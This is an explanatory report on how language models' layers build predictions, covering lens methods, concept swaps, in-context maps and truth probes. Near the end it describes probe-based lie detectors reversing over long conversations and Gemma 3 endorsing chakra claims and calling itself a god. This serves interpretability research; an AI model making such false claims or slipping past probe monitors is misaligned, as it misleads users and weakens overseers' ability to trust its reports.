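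*Lexical Reference Frames* shows how much the layer at which a model appears to settle on a prediction depends on the method used to read the layers. A rule that stops once a reading looks certain would skip 42% to 45% of the layers with the paper's own method, but at most 4% with the logit or tuned lens. The paper's method passes the vector through later layers to read it, so it saves no computation, and those layers may contribute to its early answers. On this evidence, "the layer at which the model decides" is not well defined, because a prediction can become recoverable at one depth, readable in output form at another, and safe from later revision at a third.

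### The shift from context to prediction

Interventions give better evidence for a broader change, in which the prompt matters most in earlier layers and the emerging answer in later ones. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, used prompts of the form "Four months from March is" on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They tried two ways of changing an answer from July to September:

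1. They computed the average difference between the vectors for "May" and "March" as starting months, and added it at the position of "March". If the model used the new month, it would arrive at September.
2. They computed the average difference between the last position's vectors on prompts that the model answered with "September" and those it answered with "July", and added it at the last position.

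Changing the starting month worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the answer at the last position mainly in the last third. Attention explains much of the first result, because once heads have copied the relevant information from "March" to the last position, changing the month in a later layer no longer affects the answer.

In the later layers, only the vector's direction affected the answer, not its length. The researchers could change the answer by rotating the last vector while keeping its length the same, but not by changing its length alone. This fits the final step, where lengthening a vector without changing its direction leaves the ranking of tokens the same.

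The study covers one kind of task and three models of similar size, but other results suggest a similar depth. In all the models that Curth and colleagues tested on questions about family relations, words such as "daughter" became readable with the logit lens about two thirds of the way through the layers. The output phase that Lombardo and colleagues describe begins later, at about 79% of the depth on average. The order of events is therefore better established than the exact depth of the boundary.

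The narrowing may also be less orderly than it sounds. 科技行者's *AI大模型是怎么"想好"下一个词该说什么的* (2026), a Chinese press report, summarizes a study by researchers at the University of Luxembourg and the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences. The researchers ran more than a thousand texts through six models, including versions of Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama, recorded the vectors in each layer, and compared each intermediate vector with the final vectors of all the texts.

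From almost the first layer measured, a text's vector was closer to its own endpoint than to the other endpoints on average. But in five of the models, hundreds or thousands of other endpoints were closer than its own. Some of these became farther away than the text's own endpoint, then closer again in later layers.

If a competing endpoint becomes closer to the vector than the true endpoint again after falling behind, the vector did not move straight toward the true endpoint. The points closer to the true endpoint than to a given competitor all lie on one side of a flat boundary, so a vector that has crossed to that side and continues straight to the true endpoint can't cross back. This account of the study is second-hand, and a competing endpoint is not the same as a competing word, because texts with different final vectors can have the same next token. The finding still gives a reason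 to doubt that each layer permanently eliminates some candidates.

### Whether harder problems use more depth

A standard model runs every layer for every token, so software could save computation by stopping early on tokens that are easy to predict. Kaplan (2026) explains two obstacles in *One Size Does Not Fit All*. First, checking whether a prediction has settled requires multiplying by the large unembedding matrix. Second, later tokens need the keys and values that the skipped layers would have computed, so the software has to supply substitutes.

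Two 2025 papers summarized by Curth and colleagues found no sign that models finish the useful computation in fewer layers on easy problems and leave the answer largely unchanged after that. Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of the layers adds much less to the residual stream than the first, and found no evidence that later layers combine partial results in multi-step questions. Hu and colleagues found no systematic difference between easier and harder benchmarks.

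Curth and colleagues suspected that these comparisons were too coarse, because they averaged over many answer tokens and defined difficulty loosely. The researchers used short family stories instead. For example, Anna has a son, Ben, who has a sister, Clara, and the model has to complete "Therefore, Clara is Anna's" with "daughter". Longer stories link up to ten relations, but the answer is always one token. The models had up to 14 billion parameters.

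In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories. Patching also showed that in longer stories, information about a relation moved to later positions in earlier layers, which leaves more layers for combining the relations.

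The final layers sometimes made the answer worse. In Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on the longest stories reached 50% in the middle layers and fell to 10% by the last layer, where the top token was often a blank to fill in. The researchers think this may be partly because they didn't use the chat format the model was trained on.

Training on the task made the models adapt their use of depth more to the difficulty of the story. When the researchers trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, accuracy on harder stories clearly rose in later layers. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Models trained with only small additions to the attention weights kept their language ability and handled longer stories, but they reached the answer at similar depths for stories of all lengths. Patching still showed that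 they combined information over more layers in longer stories.

*FunDM* also hints that a question's difficulty affects how many layers a model needs. At layer 20, the shortened model kept only 86% to 88% of the full model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark, compared with 94% to 95% on average. The evidence now favors some adaptive use of depth, at least in larger models, but the effect is modest and depends on how researchers measure it. The evidence does not support a general rule that harder questions need more layers.

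### How far the results apply to larger models

Almost all of these experiments used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, many of them two or more years old by late 2026. Using a lens requires access to a model's activations and weights, which companies don't release for most of their strongest systems.

The best evidence about size comes from Lombardo and colleagues, who found the same three phases at every size they tested, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. All their models use ordinary feed-forward layers, and they leave mixture-of-experts models to future work. Other findings may not hold as consistently across sizes. Curth and colleagues saw adaptive depth mainly in their larger models, so results from small ones may understate it. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found earlier decision layers in models with more parameters, but their four models came from four different families,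 so the difference could be due to training rather than size.

Some of the pattern should hold for any standard transformer, because the unembedding matrix is applied only to the last layer's vector. Whatever form a prediction takes in the middle layers, it must end up in one that this matrix can convert into token scores. The percentages are much less certain to hold for other models, since even models of similar design differ in how early their answers become readable.

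The multiple-choice and family-story experiments required an answer in a single forward pass, but a reasoning model may write many intermediate steps first, so the answer can already be easy to predict by the time the model reaches it. The answer's path through the layers might then look more like that of "City" after "New York" than that of a fact the model has to recall from scratch.

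## Intermediate steps the model computes without writing them

The lenses in the previous section show how a prediction develops. A model may also compute an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as "spider" on the prompt about legs and webs. The tuned lens tends to miss these steps because its training favors the final answer.

The spider prompt comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues. The paper introduces a different method, the Jacobian lens. On a two-step prompt with the answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but it showed only word fragments before 58% of the way through the layers.

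### What the Jacobian lens measures

A tiny change to one number in a middle-layer vector changes the numbers in the final vector when the remaining layers are run. A Jacobian is the table of these effects, with one entry for each pair of a middle-layer number and a final-layer number.

In the toy model from the start of this report, the vector after attention was (1, 2), and the feed-forward step turned any vector (a, b) into (a + b/2, b/2). Raising a by 0.01 raises the first final number by 0.01, and raising b by 0.01 raises both final numbers by 0.005. The rows of the Jacobian are therefore (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). Multiplying the Jacobian by (1, 2) gives (2, 1), the vector the model ended with.

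The match is exact only because the toy step is so simple. In a real model, the effects differ from prompt to prompt, and the table is accurate only for small changes. The researchers therefore averaged it over 1,000 passages of text and over the positions in each passage:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ ÷ ∂h_l,t over passages, positions t, and positions t′ from t onward

Jacobian lens(h_l) = logit lens(J_l h_l)

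The first line is the average change in the final vector at position t′ per small change in the layer-l vector at position t. Because t′ can come after t, the lens also detects words the model might output later in the text. If J_l left every vector unchanged, the result would be the ordinary logit lens.

Averaging across prompts separates a concept from how the model uses it on a particular prompt. As an invented example, suppose strengthening one direction in a middle layer raises the score for "spider" by 1 on each of three prompts. It also raises "8" by 2 on the first prompt (which asks about legs), "silk" by 2 on the second, and "fear" by 2 on the third. The average effect is 1 for "spider" and 0.67 for each of the other words. The lens therefore labels the direction "spider", even though the score for "spider" did not rise the most on any single prompt.

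As a tradeoff, the Jacobian lens predicts the model's next token worse than the other two lenses through most of the layers. In tests where the researchers knew which intermediate concept to expect, the Jacobian lens detected it more reliably than the others on all six kinds of prompt, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions.

### Exchanging one intermediate step for another

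Each token has its own direction in each layer, and the researchers used these directions to edit activations as well as to read them. To swap two concepts, they measured how much of the vector lay along each of the two directions and exchanged the amounts. If "spider" is the first entry of a vector and "ant" the second, the swap turns (3, 0, 5) into (0, 3, 5). (Real directions overlap, so the actual formula corrects for that.)

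Swapping "spider" for "ant" at every position of the spider prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer 6 instead of 8. Across 50 two-step prompts, replacing the intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind changed the answer to the one the new concept implied in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17%. This suggests that swapping "spider" for "ant" doesn't just change the answer directly, as it might if the "spider" direction contained a little of "8" and the "ant" direction a little of "6". In that case, the swap would work in the same layers as a swap of "8" for "6".

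A second check built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. The researchers averaged the activations over prompts that implied the concept through different clues, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the resulting vector into a part that 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when they also held the lens part at its original values. Most of what the vector encoded about the concept therefore had little influence on these answers.

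The same edit can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. Country facts changed in 42 of 48 trials and number facts in none at normal strength. Most failures occurred when the lens had barely detected the original concept, so the model may represent small numbers in a form that these directions don't match.

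An intermediate step can be in a different language from the answer. When the model had to give the Chinese antonym of 小 ("small"), the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" before the answer 大. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长, the Chinese for "long".

### Readable at two tokens, used at one

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku had already found an intermediate step on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model represented "Texas" before answering "Austin", and replacing that representation with one for "California" changed the answer to "Sacramento". *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), an independent test of the Jacobian lens, looked for the same kind of step in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. It used the questions that the model answered correctly, 25 about American cities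 and 30 about cities elsewhere.

At the city's token, the Jacobian lens usually ranked the state among its top five words from about layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from about layer 22. At the last token, "is", the state became readable around layer 23 and the capital around layer 27. These rankings could mean that the model retrieves the state at the city's token, carries it to the last token and computes the capital there.

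Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state represented at the city token and doesn't use the copy at the last token. When they swapped the state at the city token in layer 21, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 trials. For cities outside the US, swapping the country worked in 98%. The same swaps at the last token worked in at most 8% of trials for states and 22% for countries, whichever layer they tried. On the Dallas question, swapping the state at the last token made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento".

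The successful swaps are stronger evidence than the failed ones. Near the end of the network, a word's Jacobian direction increasingly resembles the direction that makes the model say the word, so adding "California" at the last token may just push the model to say "California". The model could still be using the state at that token in a form that the edit didn't change.

The questions about other countries also show that the order in which the country and capital become readable is a poor guide to whether the model uses the country. Changing the country at the city token almost always changed the answer, even though at the last token the capital became readable no later than the country in 77% of cases. That order is what one would expect if the model had memorized the capital for each city and skipped the country.

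### Arithmetic in several steps

In a longer calculation, the intermediate results appear in order. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. At the last position, 21 reached the top of the Jacobian lens's ranking about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 reached it at about 79%, and 49 reached it only in the final layers.

The researchers checked this order with activation patching. To change the first sum, 21, they took the average difference between activations on prompts where the sum was 21 and prompts where it was another number, and added it at a single layer. The answer changed to match when they did this around 71% of the way through the layers, but not earlier or later. Changing 42 worked around 79% of the way through, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers.

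In Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation also involved the concept "doubled", which seems to combine "times" and "2" into one operation. Replacing it with "tripled" made the model answer 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 also pushed the model toward 70, while replacing 21 with 63 pushed it toward 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The number 63 had different effects in the two cases, as expected if the model uses the replaced value in its remaining steps. But replacing 4 or 17 with other numbers hardly affected the answer, so the model seems to do the first addition in a form the lens doesn't show.

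In a 2025 study of how a model adds two numbers, Anthropic trained a network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers with units that were easier to interpret. The later paper applied the Jacobian lens to one of these units. The unit's input weights matched numbers that end in 5 and numbers whose last two digits are near 95, and its output weights favored 95. For 36 + 59, one part of the model can work out the last digit of the sum and another its approximate size, and a unit like this can combine them to favor 95.

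Weaker models show less orderly computation. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) applied the logit lens to GPT-NeoX-20B, a 2022 model with 44 layers. The correct result became the top prediction around layers 32 to 34 for sums up to 99, but only at the very end for larger sums. Attention carried the numbers to the last position, and the feed-forward layers seemed to combine them.

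On problems with three numbers, such as 75 + 16 − 48, the model got at most 12% right. In 62% of these problems, at most one of the three numbers was ever the top word in the lens after an attention step. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that too little of the input reached the last position. That is plausible, but they also found that the model often solved ordinary sums with only one number visible in this way, so the vector may still contain a number that the lens doesn't show.

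### Planning a rhyme

An intermediate step can involve a word the model will write several tokens later. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The Jacobian lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line.

The researchers then replaced "fight" with "light". The word before the rhyme changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light". If the model had looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, there would have been no "fight" to replace at that point. Anthropic's 2025 study had already reported planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

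"Morning" goes well with "light" in any sentence, so part of the effect may come from ordinary word association. One couplet isn't enough to distinguish this from planning, but planning is the more natural explanation because the line then ends in "light", which rhymes with "night". The model can plan ahead even though it outputs one token at a time, because the vector at one position may contain information about words far beyond the next one.

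### Automatic and flexible processing

A model works out some things without using patterns that the Jacobian lens can read. In the experiment with Spanish passages earlier in this report, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answers to questions about the language but not the language in which it continued the text. Anthropic's researchers call the processing behind the continuation automatic. They call the processing behind the answers flexible, because it can apply whatever operation the question calls for to the same piece of information.

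Another experiment used text with lines of roughly equal width. To continue such a text, a model has to keep track of the number of characters in a line so that it can break the next one in the right place. The researchers compared three tasks on the same passages:

| Task | Count in the lens? | Effect of changing counts in the forties to the sixties |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | almost never | line break stays in the same place |
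| Give the number of characters | yes | answer changes from 46 to 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | yes, most often | answer changes from F to S |

The answers in the table come from one passage, and the pattern held across eleven passages. The model must have had some measure of the line width in all three tasks, but it represented the width as a nameable number only when it had to report the width or calculate with it. The cause of this change in form is still unknown.

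To test the distinction more broadly, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit would not just delete the answer. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to almost zero. On ordinary text, the model still wrote fluently, and most of its next-token predictions changed much less.

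Even the heaviest ablation hardly affected how well Sonnet 4.5 answered multiple-choice questions, classified the sentiment of a text, judged whether a sentence was grammatical, or copied an answer out of a passage. But the ablated model did considerably worse than the smaller, unablated Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets. Because the effect differed so much between tasks, the edit probably didn't just damage the model in general.

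The division is less clear for factual knowledge. The paper counts recalling a single fact as an automatic task, but the ablation also seriously impaired answers to trivia questions. This may be because some of the questions involve more than one step, or because recognizing the right fact in a list of options is easier than producing it. The paper acknowledges that it can't predict whether a given task will depend on these patterns, so "automatic" mostly labels the tasks that survive the edit rather than explaining why they do.

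The model did much better on arithmetic word problems when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This is probably because it could refer back to the written steps instead of having to keep every intermediate result in its activations.

A model may work out an answer before it starts writing its reasoning. For 258 questions that Gemma answered correctly with step-by-step reasoning, Zahedi and colleagues checked whether the Jacobian lens ranked the final answer first at any point before the reasoning began. The final answer ranked first for 92% of questions that needed one fact, 43% of those that needed two, and 63% of those that needed a chain of deductions or changes of state. A plausible wrong answer ranked first in at most 5% of these cases. On puzzles about arranging objects in order, the right answer ranked first only 5% of the time, less often than a wrong one.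 The researchers did not edit any of these early answers, so it is unclear whether the model used them when it wrote its reasoning.

### Where in the layers this happens

In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives mostly meaningless words in roughly the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the depth, it shows concepts that often persist over several positions. After that, it mainly shows the next token.

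In one test, the model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 without writing it down. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". In the last layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word.

A lens that works poorly in early layers could make a boundary appear at 38%, so the researchers also tested for the boundary without the lens. They replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of two countries' vectors from the embedding table. In the early layers, the vector at that position changed smoothly as they varied the blend. From about 38% of the depth onward, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them, so the model's processing does seem to change around that depth.

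Earlier layers may still contain concepts a lens could read. In Gemma, the state was already readable at the city token in layer 7 of 34, about 20% of the way through the model. Where the band starts may depend on the model, the kind of concept, and how strict a ranking the researcher requires.

### What the lens leaves out

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it can identify only concepts that fit into a single token. "Blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The Anthropic researchers tried to overcome this by averaging the activations from passages that lead up to a given word, which produces a direction for the whole word. With this method, they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But the method requires a list of words chosen in advance, and like the tuned lens, it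 sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate step.

Words with many meanings are also difficult for the lens. Zahedi and colleagues' swaps almost always failed on antonyms in Gemma, but copying the entire vector from a prompt with the new word succeeded 80% of the time. The vector therefore contained the information, but not along the direction that the lens assigned to the word. The researchers suggest that averaging over contexts works well for names, which have much the same effect everywhere, and badly for a word like "flat", whose effect depends on which sense is meant. A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. The lens can show "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not that the eight legs belong to the spider.

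These patterns also make up only a small part of the activations. About 25 lens directions were typically active at a position, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain. This means the method misses most of what the model computes, although the swaps show that the patterns it does find can be important.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models, whose weights outsiders cannot examine. The company has published its code and test prompts, and lenses are available for several open models. The test on Gemma supports the central finding that researchers can read an intermediate step and change the answer by editing it. It did not cover the broad ablation results or the claim that automatic and flexible tasks use different forms of the same information.

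The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of the human brain. In this theory, many specialized processes run unconsciously in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that many of them can use. The paper argues that the patterns in the Jacobian lens play a similar role, because the model can report them, use them for many tasks, and hold only a limited number at once.

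The comparison can be disputed on several points. In the brain, the workspace is thought to depend on signals that circulate between regions, while a forward pass goes through the layers only once. The researchers did not find the separate specialized processors that the theory describes. Attention also lets a model retrieve vectors from much earlier in the text, whereas human working memory fades within seconds. One of the theory's rivals, recurrent processing theory, would seem to rule out consciousness in a standard transformer. The researchers take no position on whether language models have subjective experience, and their results on swaps and ablation do not depend on how well the comparison holds.

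## How context changes the model's internal representations

The swaps in the previous section changed a concept by hand. In normal use, the preceding text changes it, and the simplest case is a word with two meanings. "Bank" starts from the same row of the embedding table in "river bank" and "savings bank". Suppose vectors have two numbers, the first for rivers and the second for money, and "bank" starts as (1, 1). After "river", attention adds (2, 0), giving (3, 1). After "savings", it adds (0, 2), giving (1, 3). Later layers at that position receive a vector that fits one meaning better than the other.

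The change affects only this occurrence of the word, so one text can use both meanings. The causal mask allows only earlier words to cause the change. In "the bank of the river", "river" comes after "bank", so the model can use it to determine the meaning of "bank" only at "river" or a later position.

Context can even give a word a role it never had in training. *ICLR* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new product called "strawberry". Once the product is announced in the prompt, the model's representation of the word should move away from the fruit. This is an example of in-context learning. The best-known form is the few-shot prompt, which lists a few solved examples, such as countries with their capitals, before a new question.

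### Words on a hidden grid

Park and colleagues tested whether context can rearrange a model's representations of many words at once. They placed 16 common, unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 by 4 grid. They then took a random walk on the grid, moving to a horizontal or vertical neighbor at each step, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the words in that order without mentioning a grid. They counted the model's prediction as valid if it was a neighbor of the current word.

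They then looked for the grid in the model's vectors:

1. For each word, they averaged its vectors in a given layer over the latest 50 tokens.
2. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.
3. They plotted the 16 averages along the two strongest directions.

After a long enough walk, the points for layer 26 of 32 formed a grid, with each word near its neighbors. In a similar test, the researchers placed words on a ring, with "apple" and "orange" almost opposite each other. The points for these two words were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other by layer 26.

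A single number, the Dirichlet energy, measures how well the vectors fit the grid:

energy = sum of |h_i − h_j|² over all pairs of neighbors i and j

Suppose three words are in a row and each has a vector of one number. The energy is 1 + 1 = 2 if the numbers are 0, 1 and 2, and 4 + 1 = 5 if they are 0, 2 and 1. (The energy would also be low if all words had nearly the same vector, but the plots rule that out.) In Llama, the energy fell as the walk got longer and reached its minimum shortly before the predictions began to improve rapidly.

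The new arrangement can exist alongside the old one. The vectors for the days of the week normally form a circle in calendar order. When Park and colleagues put the days on a ring in scrambled order, the two strongest directions still showed the calendar circle, while the third and fourth showed the new ring. With enough context, the model nevertheless predicted the next day according to the new ring.

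### Whether the model uses the map

The model may not use the map to make its predictions, even though the map appears just before they improve. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026), a reply, offers a simpler explanation. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbors, so a model can make valid predictions by repeating a word that followed the current word earlier in the walk. Induction heads do this, and removing them made the predictions much worse.

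Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it. If a model could copy a neighbor as soon as the current word had appeared once, its accuracy after l tokens with n words would be about

1 − ((n − 1) ÷ n)^l

For 25 words and 50 tokens, this gives 87%. Llama's accuracy improved slowly at first and then quickly, which did not match this curve or a similar one that required two appearances. The mismatch rules out copying that works perfectly after one or two appearances, but real induction heads may need more repetitions than that.

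The map could be a by-product of the previous-token head on which induction depends. This head adds the previous word's vector to the current word's. In a walk around a large ring, the word before B is A half the time and C the other half, so B's average vector becomes B + ½A + ½C. If the original vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles, the squared distance between any two is 2. After the head's addition, it is 1 between neighbors, 2.5 between words two steps apart, and 3 between words farther apart. Adding information about only the previous word is therefore enough to begin arranging the words in a ring.

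Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, used the same model to try to distinguish between the two explanations. They alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, both using the same 16 words. When each kind of walk made up half of the text, both shapes appeared in the vectors, along directions at right angles to each other. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend.

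They also used activation patching, inserting the vector from the last position of a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended in the same word. In late layers, this moved the model's preference almost completely to the grid neighbors, including those never paired with that word in the ring prompt. But those pairs could have occurred in the grid prompt that supplied the vector. A late vector at the last position also already contains much of the prediction, so the result doesn't show how the model arrived at its preference.

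Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, gives better evidence. The researchers computed the average difference between grid and ring vectors and added it to new ring prompts. This recovered about 45% of the difference in preference, while random directions and directions from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Steering was much less effective for pairs missing from the prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the whole graph operate together. That is plausible, but the evidence for copying is stronger. jackransome also reproduced the map in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026) and tried to reconcile the two accounts.

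A good map may not help a model much with other tasks. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found such maps in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. The models reliably predicted valid neighbors when they only had to continue the walk, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply. The maps were about equally good in both cases.

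In a harder test, the prompt followed the walk with several pairs, each made of a word and the word two rows below it on the grid, and the model had to complete another pair. Accuracy was about 40% on the 4 by 4 grid. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates instead, so applying the rule was not the main difficulty. The vectors of the words in the example pairs also reflected the grid less faithfully than the vectors in the walk. This makes sense because each new occurrence of a word starts again from its vector in the embedding table, and attention has to retrieve anything the model learned about the word's place on the grid. Closed reasoning models, which can work out the layout in writing, succeeded only some of the time.

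### Straighter paths through the text

The grid plots average over many occurrences of a word. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, instead followed the vectors from one position to the next. If x_k is the vector at position k in some layer, then

step_k = x_(k+1) − x_k

curvature_k = angle between step_k and step_(k+1)

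For the vectors (0, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1), the steps are (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the angle between them is 45 degrees. If the third vector were (4, 0), the angle would be zero. The researchers averaged the angles over a sequence in each layer, then subtracted a later layer's average from the first layer's. The difference, which they call straightening, is positive if the path is straighter in the later layer. On a straight path, the next vector lies roughly where the last step points, which could make the next token easier to predict.

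In the middle layers of Gemma-2-27B, before any training to follow instructions, the representations of successive tokens followed a straighter path for ordinary stories than for the same words in random order. The researchers then arranged words on a 6 by 6 grid, gave the model walks of up to 1,024 tokens between neighboring words, and measured the path over short test walks near the end. Longer contexts made the path straighter in layers 15 to 25 and widened the gap between the logits of valid neighbors and those of other words.

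Across five context lengths, straightening had a correlation of 0.87 with this gap and 0.99 with the neighbors' logits alone. Each correlation rests on only five averages, and any two quantities that grow with context would be correlated. The researchers did not change the curvature to see whether predictions changed with it, so the link may not be causal.

The researchers tested whether the model was copying whole sequences by inserting the test walk once near the start of the context, which hardly changed the results. The model could still have been copying single steps, because a 6 by 6 grid has 60 connections, and a walk of 1,024 tokens crosses each about 17 times on average.

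A further experiment is harder to explain by copying. Each place on a hidden 4 by 4 grid had four words, and the model saw one of them at random whenever the walk reached that place. The researchers never showed certain pairs of words from neighboring places in a row. The model still favored these pairs over pairs from places that weren't neighbors, though less strongly than pairs it had seen, and the paths were again straighter. Simple copying cannot predict a pair that never occurred. A looser kind of copying might, because the four words for each place had related meanings, such as four animals, and a head could match a word to others with related meanings.

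The link between straightening and success did not hold on few-shot prompts. The researchers divided each example into a question ("Q: Latvia"), the formatting before the answer ("A:") and the answer itself ("Riga"). As the number of examples grew, the path through the formatting became steadily straighter, but the path through the answer did not, even though the analysis included only prompts that the model answered correctly. On riddles with five options, the answer's path was considerably less straight at the eighth example than at the first. Straightening therefore seems to accompany text that continues a predictable pattern, rather than in-context learning in general.

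### True and false statements over a conversation

Context can also change how a model represents whole statements. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a model trained for chat. They gave it yes-or-no questions with "Yes" or "No" already filled in as the answer, and trained a probe on the vector at that word to separate true answers from false ones. The probe amounts to a direction, and the farther a vector lies along it, the more "factual" the probe rates the answer.

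For each question, the researchers subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, then added up the differences across each set of questions. If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question contributes 5. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 2, the question contributes −3, and the wrong answer now scores as more factual.

A simple prompt was enough to cause such a reversal. When the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few inverted answers, false answers moved to the "factual" side. The first probe may therefore have detected which answer the situation called for rather than which was true. To correct for this, the researchers added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data, so that the probe had to use a direction that separated true answers from false ones whether or not the model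 was supposed to answer falsely.

They then tested the improved probe on existing conversations, which they inserted as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model talks about its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centers in the body, according to some religious traditions) and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the probe's scores reversed for questions about the topic, while general facts stayed mostly on the correct side. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

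| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The researchers treat denying conscious experience as the factual answer to the consciousness questions, but that is open to dispute. The chakra questions are less ambiguous, and their result is even clearer.

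The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a staged argument between two models, the scores swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. Two science fiction stories had much weaker effects. One about a language model that becomes conscious shifted the scores somewhat, and one about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed them. When the chakra conversation ended with the model criticizing its earlier replies, the scores moved part of the way back. Lampinen and colleagues interpret these shifts as role-play, with the vectors reflecting the part the model is playing rather than a lasting change in what it knows. The rapid swings in the argument support this interpretation, although the study doesn't identify the mechanism.

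The finding is a problem for using probes as lie detectors. A probe that works on isolated questions can give the opposite answer in a long conversation about the same topic, and checking it on general facts would not reveal the failure. Including one kind of misleading context in the training data did not prevent this. The same concern applies to any method that gives a direction one fixed meaning, including sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens.

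Steering can fail in the same way. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a probe on the vector just before the answer and pushed the activations along its direction. Without a prior conversation, this made the model more likely to answer "yes" to chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "no". But on the consciousness questions, steering had similar effects before and after the conversation, so steering that works as expected in one long context may not work in another.

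The study covers only a few conversations, and its main measurements were taken after the answer was filled in, so they can't show that the reversed vectors caused the model's answers. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Larger models may therefore be more prone to these reversals, though three sizes from one family are not much evidence. Qwen3 14B also showed the opposite-day reversal, but it wasn't accurate enough on the other questions for a useful test.

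### Context as a temporary change to the weights

The weights stay fixed in all these experiments, but *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for a change to the weights that would have had the same effect as the context.

Let a be the vector that enters the feed-forward step at "bank" when there is no context, and a′ the vector when "river" comes before it. In the example at the start of this section, a = (1, 1) and a′ = (3, 1). The feed-forward step first multiplies its input by a matrix W. The aim is to find a change ΔW that makes the input without context produce the same result as the input with context:

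a (W + ΔW) = a′ W

Subtracting aW from both sides leaves

a ΔW = (a′ − a) W

The smallest change that satisfies this is

ΔW = aᵀ (a′ − a) W ÷ |a|²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a column, and |a|² is the dot product of a with itself. Multiplying the formula by a turns aᵀ into |a|², which cancels the division and leaves (a′ − a)W, as required.

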